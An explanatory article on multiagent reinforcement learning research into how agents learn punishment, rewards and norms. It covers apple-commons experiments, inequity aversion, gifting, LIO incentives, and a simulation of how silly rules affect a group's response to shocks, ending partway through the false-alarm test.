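# Learned punishment, norms and recovery from change in multiagent reinforcement learning

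## Learning agents, punishment and norms

Multiagent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The environment is usually a simple simulated world, such as a grid of squares with food to gather. Since about 2017, researchers have used such worlds to study norms. In this literature, a norm is a shared classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved, backed by sanctions. An agent sanctions another by rewarding or punishing it for its behaviour.

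One line of this work comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Raphael Köster and Joel Leibo of the AI company DeepMind, and their colleagues. They claim that agents with no built-in idea of a rule can learn by trial and error to punish violators and to comply. They also claim that groups with many rules, even pointless ones, recover faster when something disrupts their settled behavior. The two claims need separate evidence, because a group could learn to enforce its rules well and still cope badly once those rules no longer fit its circumstances.

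*Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) compares reinforcement learning with the mathematical tools social scientists already had for studying norms. Classical game theory is used to identify which patterns of behaviour experienced players would stick to. Evolutionary game theory models a large population in which the more successful strategies become more common. In reinforcement learning, each agent must learn how the world works and improve its own conduct as it goes, so a researcher can watch a norm form, or fail to form, from the beginning.

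### How agents learn, alone and together

With a single agent the process is a loop. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a reward, which is just a number; the world then moves to a new state and the loop starts again. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, usually in the form of probabilities over actions. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

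r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, shows how trial and error can improve a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in state s. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it takes a random one, so that it goes on discovering things. After each step it corrects the estimate:

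Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent has just found (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′) and what it had expected. The learning rate α sets how much the estimate changes. When there are too many states to store the estimates in a table, a neural network approximates them instead. A delayed reward or loss changes the estimates for earlier actions only gradually, and many irrelevant actions occur in between. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss is called the credit-assignment problem, and it becomes harder as the delay grows.

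With several agents the formal model is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, use a version with these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- for each of N agents, a set Aᵢ of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take those actions together;
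- a reward function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) for each agent separately;
- an observation function O(s, i), which gives agent i its own partial view of the state.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present joint action, whatever happened earlier. Agent i tries to maximise its expected discounted return from the starting state s₀,

Vᵢ(s₀) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, a₁,ₜ, …, a_N,ₜ)],

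where every agent draws its actions from its own policy. The subscripts hold the difficulty. Agent i controls one of the N actions, and its return depends on all of them.

Most of the experiments on norms use independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards and treats the others as part of the scenery. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out what this does to the problem that agent i faces. The transition function it experiences is an average over whatever the others happen to do:

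Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

with the sum running over the possible actions a₋ᵢ of all the other agents and the product over their policies πⱼ. The physics of the world, T, stays fixed. The policies πⱼ keep changing, because the other agents are learning too, and so the world appears to agent i to change its behaviour. Eating a certain berry may be harmless on Monday and expensive on Tuesday, when the neighbours have learned to punish it. The technical name is non-stationarity, and it can send agents round in circles, each adapting to what the other has just stopped doing.

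Despite the trouble, one reason to let agents learn independently is that a central learner choosing for all of them would have to search through joint actions, and two agents with six actions each already have 36. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small foraging task on an 11 by 11 grid, where two agents had to collect two items, one of which needed both agents at once. The independent learners improved faster, and both methods eventually learned the best solution, which takes 13 steps. Independent learning also suits the study of norms because there is no central planner that could impose the norm.

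Independent learning lacks general convergence guarantees. Theorists understand well where independent learners end up on average in one-shot games, but where they end up in Markov games is "much less understood", according to *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026). Convergence proofs exist for special classes of Markov games, such as the Markov potential games that *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) builds on. A simulation in which agents forage, break taboos and punish one another does not obviously belong to such a class, so researchers run it many times and measure what happens.

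### Good and bad equilibria

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium need not be good, and a game can have several. The standard example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. If both hunt hare, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium because a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium because a hunter who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 2.

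Albrecht and colleagues use this game to explain why learners drift towards the worse outcome. Suppose the other hunter chooses stag with probability p. Stag then gives an average reward of 4p and hare gives 2 + p, so stag is better only if p is above two thirds. Untrained agents act more or less at random, so p starts near one half, where stag gives 2 and hare gives 2.5. Both agents shift towards hare, which lowers p and increases hare's advantage, so they have learned not to hunt together by the time they can hunt competently.

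Punishment has the same structure. If most members of a group punish violations, breaking the rules is not worthwhile and the group is orderly. If nobody else punishes, a lone punisher ends up worse off and deters no one. A group can settle into either pattern. Enforcement can also keep a harmful pattern in place, because anyone who departs from it alone is punished. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that habits, infrastructure and network effects can also make it difficult or even impossible for a group to leave a bad equilibrium.

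### Who decides what is wrong, and who punishes it

The theory of norms behind Hadfield's experiments comes from the study of law. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast objected to the common assumption that law is whatever a government with police and courts enforces. They had worked out an alternative model two years earlier. They define a normative social order as an equilibrium in which people's conduct systematically follows the community's shared evaluations of behaviour. A classification scheme determines which acts are punishable, and ordinary members do the punishing.

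The model has one seller and two buyers who interact repeatedly. In any period the seller may get the chance to do something that benefits the seller and harms a buyer, such as cutting corners on a delivery. A buyer can respond only by refusing to buy in the next period, and only a joint boycott is strong enough to deter the seller. But each buyer's view of what counts as a breach of contract is private, so buyer B does not know when buyer A has a grievance, and the seller does not know what to avoid.

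An institution that publicly labels acts as breach or not breach removes this obstacle, even if it cannot punish anybody, provided two conditions hold. First, the labels must agree with each buyer's own judgment often enough to make an occasional boycott worthwhile. Second, each buyer must expect the other to join in, and the seller must expect both to do so. Hadfield and Weingast derive from these conditions several features that lawyers usually defend on moral grounds: the labels must be public, clear, stable and general, and someone must have recognised authority to settle doubtful cases.

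Medieval Iceland came close to this arrangement. From about 930 to 1262, the island had a yearly assembly and a lawspeaker, whose job was to memorise and state the law. Enforcement was private and depended on people's willingness to take part. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *Law without the State*, treat Iceland as a case of decentralised collective punishment, along with gold-rush California and the medieval merchants of Europe and the Mediterranean.

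The model establishes that an orderly equilibrium can exist but does not explain how one arises. Hadfield and Weingast write that they do not yet know how to build one where none exists. Learning experiments can address part of that gap. Köster and colleagues supply the classification ready-made, as the lawspeaker did, and test whether self-interested agents will learn to enforce it.

### The cost of punishing

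In Iceland, as in the model, people who were not harmed by the violation do much of the punishing. This third-party punishment ranges from a disapproving remark to expulsion or violence. It matters because a victim acting alone is often too weak to deter anyone. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call it the distinctive feature of human groups in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*.

Punishment also raises a question of motive. Suppose ten households share a well, and each act of pollution lowers every household's payoff by 1. A household can prevent the next act by confronting the polluter, which lowers its own payoff by 3. This saves the village 10 in total, but the household that does the confronting loses 3 and saves only 1. Every household benefits from punishment but would rather another household carried it out. If all ten reason this way, no one confronts the polluter.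 Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem because it arises from the remedy for the first-order problem, the temptation to pollute.

The two-buyer model avoids this problem because both buyers are indispensable, so neither can shirk and still enjoy the deterrence that the other provides. In a village with ten possible punishers, one may be able to. The experiments avoid the problem by design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that some agents were punishers and had them give up some reward to signal it. Köster and colleagues gave an agent that punished a violator a reward larger than what it lost by punishing. Both choices are reasonable for the questions the experiments addressed, but neither experiment can show that agents would learn to punish at a loss to themselves.

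### Important rules and silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules from silly rules. Keeping or breaking an important rule directly affects welfare. For example, drivers who observe a speed limit make accidents less likely for everyone else. A silly rule, such as their example of a dress code, has no direct effect on welfare, although people enforce it like any other. Someone who goes out in public without the expected head covering may offend people and may suffer for it, but the bare head itself does no material harm.

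The 2018 definition of an important rule refers to benefits for other people, but the important rule in the 2020 experiment, a taboo on a poisonous berry, mainly protects the agent that would have eaten it. A food taboo passes on knowledge that an individual would struggle to acquire alone. Evidence about how agents learn such a rule may not apply to rules that solve a conflict of interest, such as speed limits.

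"Silly" refers to the rule's material effect, not its meaning to the people who keep it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke both the shafts and the feathers, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. Yet these practices are rules. The one man who made overlong arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village.

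It can be hard for members of a group to tell useful rules from useless ones. Some Latin American peoples add ash to the pot when they cook maize, and generally give tradition as the reason. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. Köster and colleagues cite the custom as an example of a rule that works even if the people following it do not understand why. A learner who cannot see the cause has to treat useful and useless rules alike. This matters for the surprising finding of the 2018 and 2020 experiments that silly rules can help a group learn enforcement and withstand a shock.

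### Three ways to cope with a shift

A shift is a change in beliefs, payoffs, population or rules that unsettles an existing equilibrium. Writers on norms call groups that handle shifts well robust, adaptable or resilient, and these words can mean at least three different things. A market like the one in Hadfield and Weingast's model, where buyers keep sellers honest by boycotting cheats, can illustrate all of them.

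If a false rumour spreads that buyers have stopped boycotting, traders who believe it will stay away. If enough of them do, a healthy market will collapse even though buyers still boycott as reliably as ever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use "robustness" to mean keeping a good equilibrium in such a case, which requires people to find out that enforcement still works before too many have left.

Now suppose the rumour is true. Buyers really have stopped boycotting, so cheating pays and every further purchase is a bad bet. The group then does best to leave the old equilibrium as quickly as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this adaptability and measure it by how fast the group collapses. The term is odd, since most people would expect an adaptable group to survive, but these agents can only stay in the group or quit for a payoff of zero, so a fast collapse is the best result available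 to them.

In a third case, enforcement works but the rules no longer fit. For example, traders may begin to sell new goods or deal at a distance, and nobody knows what counts as cheating. To cope, the group must move to a new equilibrium, with new labels for acts and a new shared expectation of who will punish what. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) contrasts human groups, which can do this, with those of bees and ants, which are stable but cannot build something different. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation itself as the process by which a society selects and re-selects its equilibria.

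Good information about whether the neighbours still punish helps in the first two of the three cases, because traders can use it to tell a false alarm from a true one. It helps much less when traders need a new rule, and reliable punishment of every departure from the old one may even hold them back. Results on norms and shocks therefore need to be sorted by which of the three cases the experiment tested, since surviving a false alarm does not show that agents can find a new way to cooperate.

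## How learning agents came to punish and reward one another, 2017–2020

An agent that nobody has taught to punish begins by acting at random, with no information about what its actions do. In most of these experiments, one action fires a beam that affects any agent it hits, for example by cutting that agent's reward or removing it from the game for a while. The agent will learn to use the beam only if it fires often enough by chance to gain some experience, the beam changes what the target does, and that change brings the shooter a reward that its learning algorithm can connect with the shot.

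An untrained agent gets experience of firing the beam by chance, since with eight actions it fires about once every eight steps. Unless the beam physically removes the target, the target takes longer to react, because it learns from its losses only gradually.

It is hard for an agent to learn that punishing others benefits it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, using an agent that can give up some of its own reward to reward another. A standard learner maximises its return within one episode, meaning one run of the game before it resets. The recipient changes its policy only after many learning updates, which usually span several episodes. The giver therefore ends the episode with less reward and no visible benefit, and it learns to stop giving. An agent that gives up reward to fine a wrongdoer has the same problem if its only benefit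 is the wrongdoer's better behaviour later on.

Even a direct reward may not be enough to teach agents a helpful act. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), agents had to open their own doors with a key and then drop it for others to use. An extra reward of 1 for dropping the key sped up learning, but the best agents still struggled. When agents instead lost 0.5 for every step they held the key after opening their doors, they seemed to avoid the key altogether.

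An agent has a motive to sanction when sanctioning raises the return it is trained to maximise. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried three sources for that motive: the environment's payoffs, a drive they built into the agent's reward, and the agent's own learning about how a sanction changes the recipient.

### A beam that removes competitors

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put agents on a grid with patches of apples. The chance that an apple grows back on a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 10 percent with more than four, 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. A patch picked bare stays bare until the 1,000-step game resets. Each agent does best by picking fast, even though the group would do better if everyone left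 some apples behind.

The agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses some apples and the shooter loses a little time aiming.

The agents learned by Q-learning with a neural network and went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they wandered around, picked the apples they found, and soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 they began using the beam again. On a nearly bare map, an agent that removed a rival could eat the apples the rival would have taken. The agents first fired when apples were very scarce and later when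 they were more plentiful, and the harvest rose to slightly above its original level. With fewer agents on the map at once, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

The agents could discover this use of the beam because the shooter benefited within the same episode, without waiting for the target to learn anything. But agents did not learn restraint from being shot, because the shooter benefited from removing any competitor, even one that left the last apples alone.

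Perolat and colleagues also estimated what agents earned when different numbers of them used the beam. Late in training, an agent that used it earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map.

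It is doubtful that any of this counts as sanctioning. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) allow that a sanction can work indirectly, by delaying the target's future rewards or making them less likely, as removal from the game does. But they also require that all the agents know which events are sanctions. The agents in the apple commons had no such common knowledge, and they did not direct removal at any particular kind of conduct.

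### A built-in dislike of unequal rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a reason to punish that the environment did not supply. They borrowed a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having less than others and, usually more mildly, dislike having more. Agent i learns from a subjective reward:

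uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the reward from the environment, N is the number of agents, and both sums run over all the other agents j. The quantity eⱼ is a running total of agent j's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The factor λ and the discount factor γ together set how quickly past rewards fade. Without this smoothing, an agent would fall behind for one step every time anyone else ate an apple. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they liken to guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

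A fine replaced the removal beam. It takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while an apple is worth 1. Suppose an agent with α = 5 and no guilt term has a running total of 3 in a group of five, where one agent has 11 and the other three have 2 each. Its envy penalty is 5/4 × 8 = 10 on every step. If it fines the leader, its own total falls to 2 and the leader's to −39, which removes the penalty. The agent therefore benefits immediately from giving up 1, whether or not the leader changes its behavior.

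In Harvest, a version of the apple commons with five agents, one envious agent was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable. It fined agents that got ahead by picking too fast, and they learned to hold back. However, the group lost a huge amount of reward to these fines.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. A fine makes free-riding less attractive but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked much better. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two consistently cleaned. But this works only if most of the group has the guilt term, because selfish agents can exploit those that do.

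Hughes and colleagues describe the guilt and envy penalties as an early warning system. Overpicking creates inequality almost immediately, long before its damage appears, which makes credit assignment easier. They tested this explanation by delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, and in both games the delay removed the benefit.

A smaller experiment shows that the envy term punishes agents for having more, even when they have done nothing wrong. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's uncollected apples, but it gained no apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while purely selfish agents had no reason to. In Harvest, the agents who are ahead happen to be the ones who pick too much, so punishing them benefits the group.

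The experiment also leaves open where the dislike of inequality comes from. Hughes and colleagues mention the hypothesis that evolution favoured fairness in humans, but they did not show that this dislike would evolve in learning agents.

### Handing over reward

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents pay one another. They rebuilt the apple commons with ten agents, kept the removal beam, and added a gifting beam that divides one unit of reward equally among the agents in range. They compared three ways to fund the gifts:

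- In the zero-sum version, the giver loses what it gives.
- With a fixed budget, each agent has 40 units per episode that it can give away but cannot keep.
- With a replenishable budget, an agent gains one unit to give away for every two apples it collects.

From roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500, agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse as agents that could not give. The zero-sum agents had only a small dip and settled at their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

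Lupu and Precup think that agents giving gifts in return for restraint explains at most part of the result. Training forces agents to act randomly now and then, so a zero-sum agent sometimes gives away reward by accident, but only if another agent is in range. It can avoid the loss by removing that agent first. Zero-sum agents therefore learned to aim the removal beam long before apples ran short. During the period when the other groups collapsed, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents trained without gifts, and far more accurately.

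Lupu and Precup also found some evidence of restraint when they tested agents from various stages of training with both beams switched off. Zero-sum agents from episodes 1,500 to 3,000 were slower to become greedy than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup attribute this to gifts received during training. But the restraint faded, and by the end agents in all three versions had practically stopped giving. A giver bears the whole loss, and since the agents could not tell one another apart, they could not return favours or withhold gifts from cheats.

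Gifts may do more in games where the good outcome lasts without them once agents reach it, unlike the apple commons, where restraint collapses as soon as nobody rewards or enforces it. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied risky coordination games, which include the Stag Hunt, and found that gifting led selfish learners to the better equilibrium more often. The agents can then stay there without further gifts.

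### Learning what a payment does

Yang and colleagues directly addressed the difficulty of linking a sanction to its later benefit. Their simplest test, the Escape Room, has two agents. One can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while the other pulls a lever, and any move carries a 1-point penalty. Selfish agents have no reason to go to the lever. If the agent at the door gave the lever-puller 2 points, the lever-puller would end up with 1 and the giver with 8. When Yang and colleagues simply let standard learners reward others, some pairs found this solution, but results varied widely between runs.

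Their own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an incentive function in addition to its policy. This is a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions, and sets a payment to each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient j gets its reward from the environment plus whatever the others pay it.
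2. Each recipient updates its policy in the ordinary way. If θⱼ stands for the parameters of its policy, the new ones are θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + κgⱼ, where κ is the learning rate and gⱼ is the direction that raises its total reward, payments included.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer i adjusts the parameters ηᵢ of its incentive function to raise Jᵢ, its own environmental return in the second episode, with a deduction for what it paid in the first.

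Leaving out the deduction, the payer follows this gradient:

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ (∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ)

The sum runs over the recipients. The first factor measures how a change in the incentives would have changed what recipient j learned, and the second measures how that change in j's policy affects the return of the agent giving the incentives. An LIO agent calculates this connection, which an ordinary learner would have to find by chance across many episodes.

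LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward in the Escape Room, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair did better than agents with Hughes's inequity aversion and almost as well as a central controller trained on the joint reward.

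The harvester's rewards also became less selective once its partner had stopped making mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested the harvester's incentive function on scripted partners during training. For the first 35,000 episodes, it generally gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. After 40,000, it rewarded misses as well, probably because its real partner no longer missed and so gave it no examples of misses to learn from. Agents may similarly lose the ability to recognise violations in a group where everyone complies.

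LIO agents can only give rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how agents learn to punish. An LIO agent must also know or estimate the other agents' policies, which requires access to their observations, actions and rewards. It must know how they learn, and they cannot refuse the rewards it gives them. It also rewards whatever behaviour benefits itself. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected.

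### Where the motive comes from

In the apple commons, the environment's rewards give agents a reason to remove rivals, since doing so frees up apples. This approach requires the fewest assumptions, but it means agents sanction others only when they benefit from it themselves. Removal helped the group only because the map had too many harvesters. The gifting experiment also relies on the environment's rewards, but there they discourage giving, so agents stop giving gifts.

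Hughes and colleagues built the motive to punish into their agents. An envious agent does not face the second-order free-rider problem, because punishing relieves its envy even when everyone else enjoys the improved harvest without punishing anyone. The experiment is therefore a good test of what such a drive would do in a group, but it does not test how agents might come to punish without one. Only LIO derives an agent's motive from the recipient's changed behaviour, which is how deterrence is supposed to work, and it needs far more information about other agents than a person usually has about a neighbour.

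None of the four designs includes a classification scheme. Agents remove whoever is in the way, fine whoever is ahead or reward whoever is useful, and two members of a group may treat the same act in opposite ways. Adding third-party punishment does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), populations with third-party punishment cooperated more than those with only direct punishment, but they never eliminated unjust punishment. The later berry experiment by Köster and colleagues does include a classification scheme, and the agents' motive to punish again comes from the environment.

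Recent work is fairly critical of these methods. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that inequity-averse agents need to see one another's rewards, "a signal that exists in simulation but rarely outside it". Their agents estimate others' rewards from a model of their own. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, but in the apple commons true rewards gave the highest collective return. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, add that inequity aversion and LIO are sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

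Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, let several standard learners punish others at a loss to themselves and found that these learners often failed to cooperate. The researchers also call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing directly rewards the punisher. Their own agents learn to recognise harmful acts and punish less when punishment has not been working. But the researchers wrote the formula that determines whether and how hard these agents punish, so the motive is still built in.

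## A simulation of groups under shock, 2018–2019

The claim that groups with many rules cope better with shocks comes from a computer simulation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released in 2018 and published in 2019. Each agent knows everything about its world at the start except the share of group members who punish violations. It estimates that share with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Its only decision is when to leave the group, which makes this an optimal stopping problem. The agents follow the best policy for their current beliefs, whereas reinforcement learning agents would have to find a policy by trial and error.

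The researchers supply both the rules and the punishers, rather than asking where a motive to punish comes from, and watch what happens when members become unsure how many punishers there are. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield give the reasoning in *Legible Normativity*, a June 2018 conference abstract: where there are many silly rules, people find out faster and more accurately whether others enforce the important ones.

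### One period, step by step

The setting is adapted from Hadfield and Weingast's model. A group has 100 members and a fixed set of rules that everyone knows. Some members are punishers, who always punish a violation they witness as bystanders, and the rest never do. Nobody changes type. The potential violator is an outsider, whom the researchers call a scofflaw. Each period runs as follows:

1. Every member decides whether to stay or quit. Quitting pays 0.
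2. Those who stay form random pairs, and each pair draws a rule, which may be important or silly.
3. Punishers pay a cost c to signal that they will punish. The others see the signals.
4. Chance makes one member of each pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. The members learn whether their rule is important or silly.
6. The scofflaw keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
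7. Under an important rule, the victim gets +1 if the scofflaw complied and −1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. The bystander gains nothing in either case.

Nobody has to punish anyone, because scofflaws comply whenever the bystander is a punisher. Members learn about enforcement from the signals, which are equally informative whether the rule is important or silly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the cost c in three inconsistent ways. In the sequence above, punishers pay c before anyone knows who will be the bystander, so every punisher pays in every period. Elsewhere in the text, punishers pay only when they are bystanders. The payoff formula, read literally, has punishers pay c as victims and receive c as bystanders, which is probably a slip. The calculations below follow the sequence, with non-punishers paying nothing. If punishers paid only as bystanders,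 the average cost would be half as large.

Let θ be the true share of punishers. A member is the victim in half of its interactions, so its average payoff from an important interaction is (2θ − 1)/2 before signalling costs. This is +0.1 when θ is 0.6 and −0.1 when θ is 0.4. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers.

### What members believe

Each member's belief about θ takes the form of a Beta distribution, a common way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. Two numbers describe it, α and β, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers the member has met so far. The member's estimate of θ is

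α / (α + β)

Meeting a punisher adds 1 to α, and meeting a non-punisher adds 1 to β. The larger α and β are, the less each meeting changes the estimate of θ. A confident member that starts with α = 30 and β = 20 and an unsure one that starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 both estimate θ at 0.6. If each then meets two non-punishers, the confident member's estimate falls to 30/52, or 0.58, and the unsure member's falls to 1.2/4, or 0.30.

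A member may stay after its estimate drops below one half, because staying brings more information, and if the low estimate was only bad luck, the member can expect many profitable periods. How long it is worth staying depends on how much the member expects to lose while it gathers that information. Once a member quits, it stays out for good, because it sees nothing further, so its belief doesn't change and the reasons for quitting still hold in the next period.

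### Adding silly rules without removing important ones

Density, written d, is the probability that an interaction falls under a silly rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add these silly interactions to the important ones instead of replacing any. They measure time in timesteps of 1/(1 − d) interactions, so a timestep has one important interaction on average at every density. A timestep has one interaction in total at d = 0 and ten at d = 0.9, where an average of nine are silly.

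This requires a change to the discount factor γ. If members discounted by the same amount per interaction at every density, those in dense groups would value important interactions less, simply because more silly ones came in between. The adjusted discount factor is

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

It follows from equating the total discounted payoff of staying forever with and without silly rules. Let E be the average payoff of an important interaction. Without silly rules, staying is worth E/(1 − γ). With silly rules at density d, only a fraction 1 − d of interactions have a payoff, so staying is worth (1 − d)E/(1 − γ_d). With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.9, γ_d is 0.99, and both expressions equal 10E.

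With this adjustment, groups of different density have the same important interactions and differ only in how much their members observe and how much they give up for signals. The adjustment also favors silly rules, because people in a real group may spend time on etiquette that they would otherwise spend trading or hunting.

### If signalling were free

When c is zero, silly interactions provide information at no cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how valuable this is by calculating the value of perfect information, which is how much more a member could expect to earn if it knew θ exactly. Let V(θ) be the value of staying forever when the share of punishers is θ. A fully informed member stays if V(θ) is positive and quits otherwise, so it earns the larger of V(θ) and 0. An ordinary member with beliefs α and β earns some smaller amount V(α, β), even if it decides as well as it can.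 The difference is

VPI = E[max{V(θ), 0}] − V(α, β)

where the expectation is over the member's beliefs about θ. The researchers prove that VPI goes to zero as d goes to 1. With enough silly rules, then, an ordinary member does almost as well as one that knows the truth.

The proof uses a simple policy in which the member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions, then decides permanently whether to stay. The member watches 10 interactions at d = 0.99, of which 0.1 are important on average, and 100 at d = 0.9999, of which 0.01 are important on average. As d approaches 1, the number of observations grows without limit and the expected number of important ones falls to zero, so in the limit the member learns θ without risk. The best policy must do at least as well as this one, so its shortfall also disappears.

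The proof covers only the limit, so it doesn't show how much silly rules help at moderate densities. It also requires signals to be free. A punisher loses c/(1 − d) per timestep, and for any positive c this loss grows without bound as d approaches 1, so beyond some density it exceeds the value of membership.

### Three tests

To test the effect of signals that lower payoffs, the researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting. The three tests differ in members' initial beliefs and in how many members are actually punishers.

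| Test | Starting belief (α:β) | True share of punishers | Does membership pay, before signalling costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 30:20 | 0.6 | Yes |
| False alarm | 1.2:0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Real decline | 1.2:0.8 | 0.4 | No |

#### A stable group

Members of the stable group are confident and correct, as they might be after many years together. The researchers tried 20 signalling costs and densities from 0 to 0.95, and silly rules only harmed these groups. At a cost of 0.02, the densest groups collapsed rapidly, while the least dense kept their size. At lower costs, more of the dense groups survived.

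A punisher's accounts explain the pattern. Membership earns it 0.1 per timestep and costs it c/(1 − d), so it breaks even when

c = 0.1(1 − d)

At a signalling cost of 0.02, a punisher loses a fifth of its gain to signalling at density 0 and all of it at density 0.8. At density 0.95, signalling costs four times the gain. At density 0.9, the break-even cost is 0.01, but silly rules stop being worthwhile at a lower cost because the information they provide has to justify the extra signalling.

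Only punishers bear the cost of punishing, so a high cost drives them out first. It can also destroy the whole group, because the remaining members then meet mostly non-punishers. A member starting from 30:20 has to meet only ten non-punishers in a row before its estimate falls to one half, which takes about one timestep at density 0.9.

In the simulation, silly rules help only when members are uncertain about enforcement and signalling is a small burden. A group that is sure its punishers will act does better without silly rules. Later summaries can obscure these conditions. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how language models handle norms, cites the study for the claim that silly rules are "essential to the stability of the normative system", and Hadfield said in the 2025 talk that such rules do a lot to maintain a group's normative structure.

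#### A false alarm

In the false alarm, enforcement is as good as before, but members have lost confidence in it. The researchers represent this by changing the starting belief from 30:20 to 1.2:0.8. The average estimate stays at 0.6, so members aren't more pessimistic at first. But their beliefs now change easily, so an early run of non-punishers can lead them to leave a group worth staying in.

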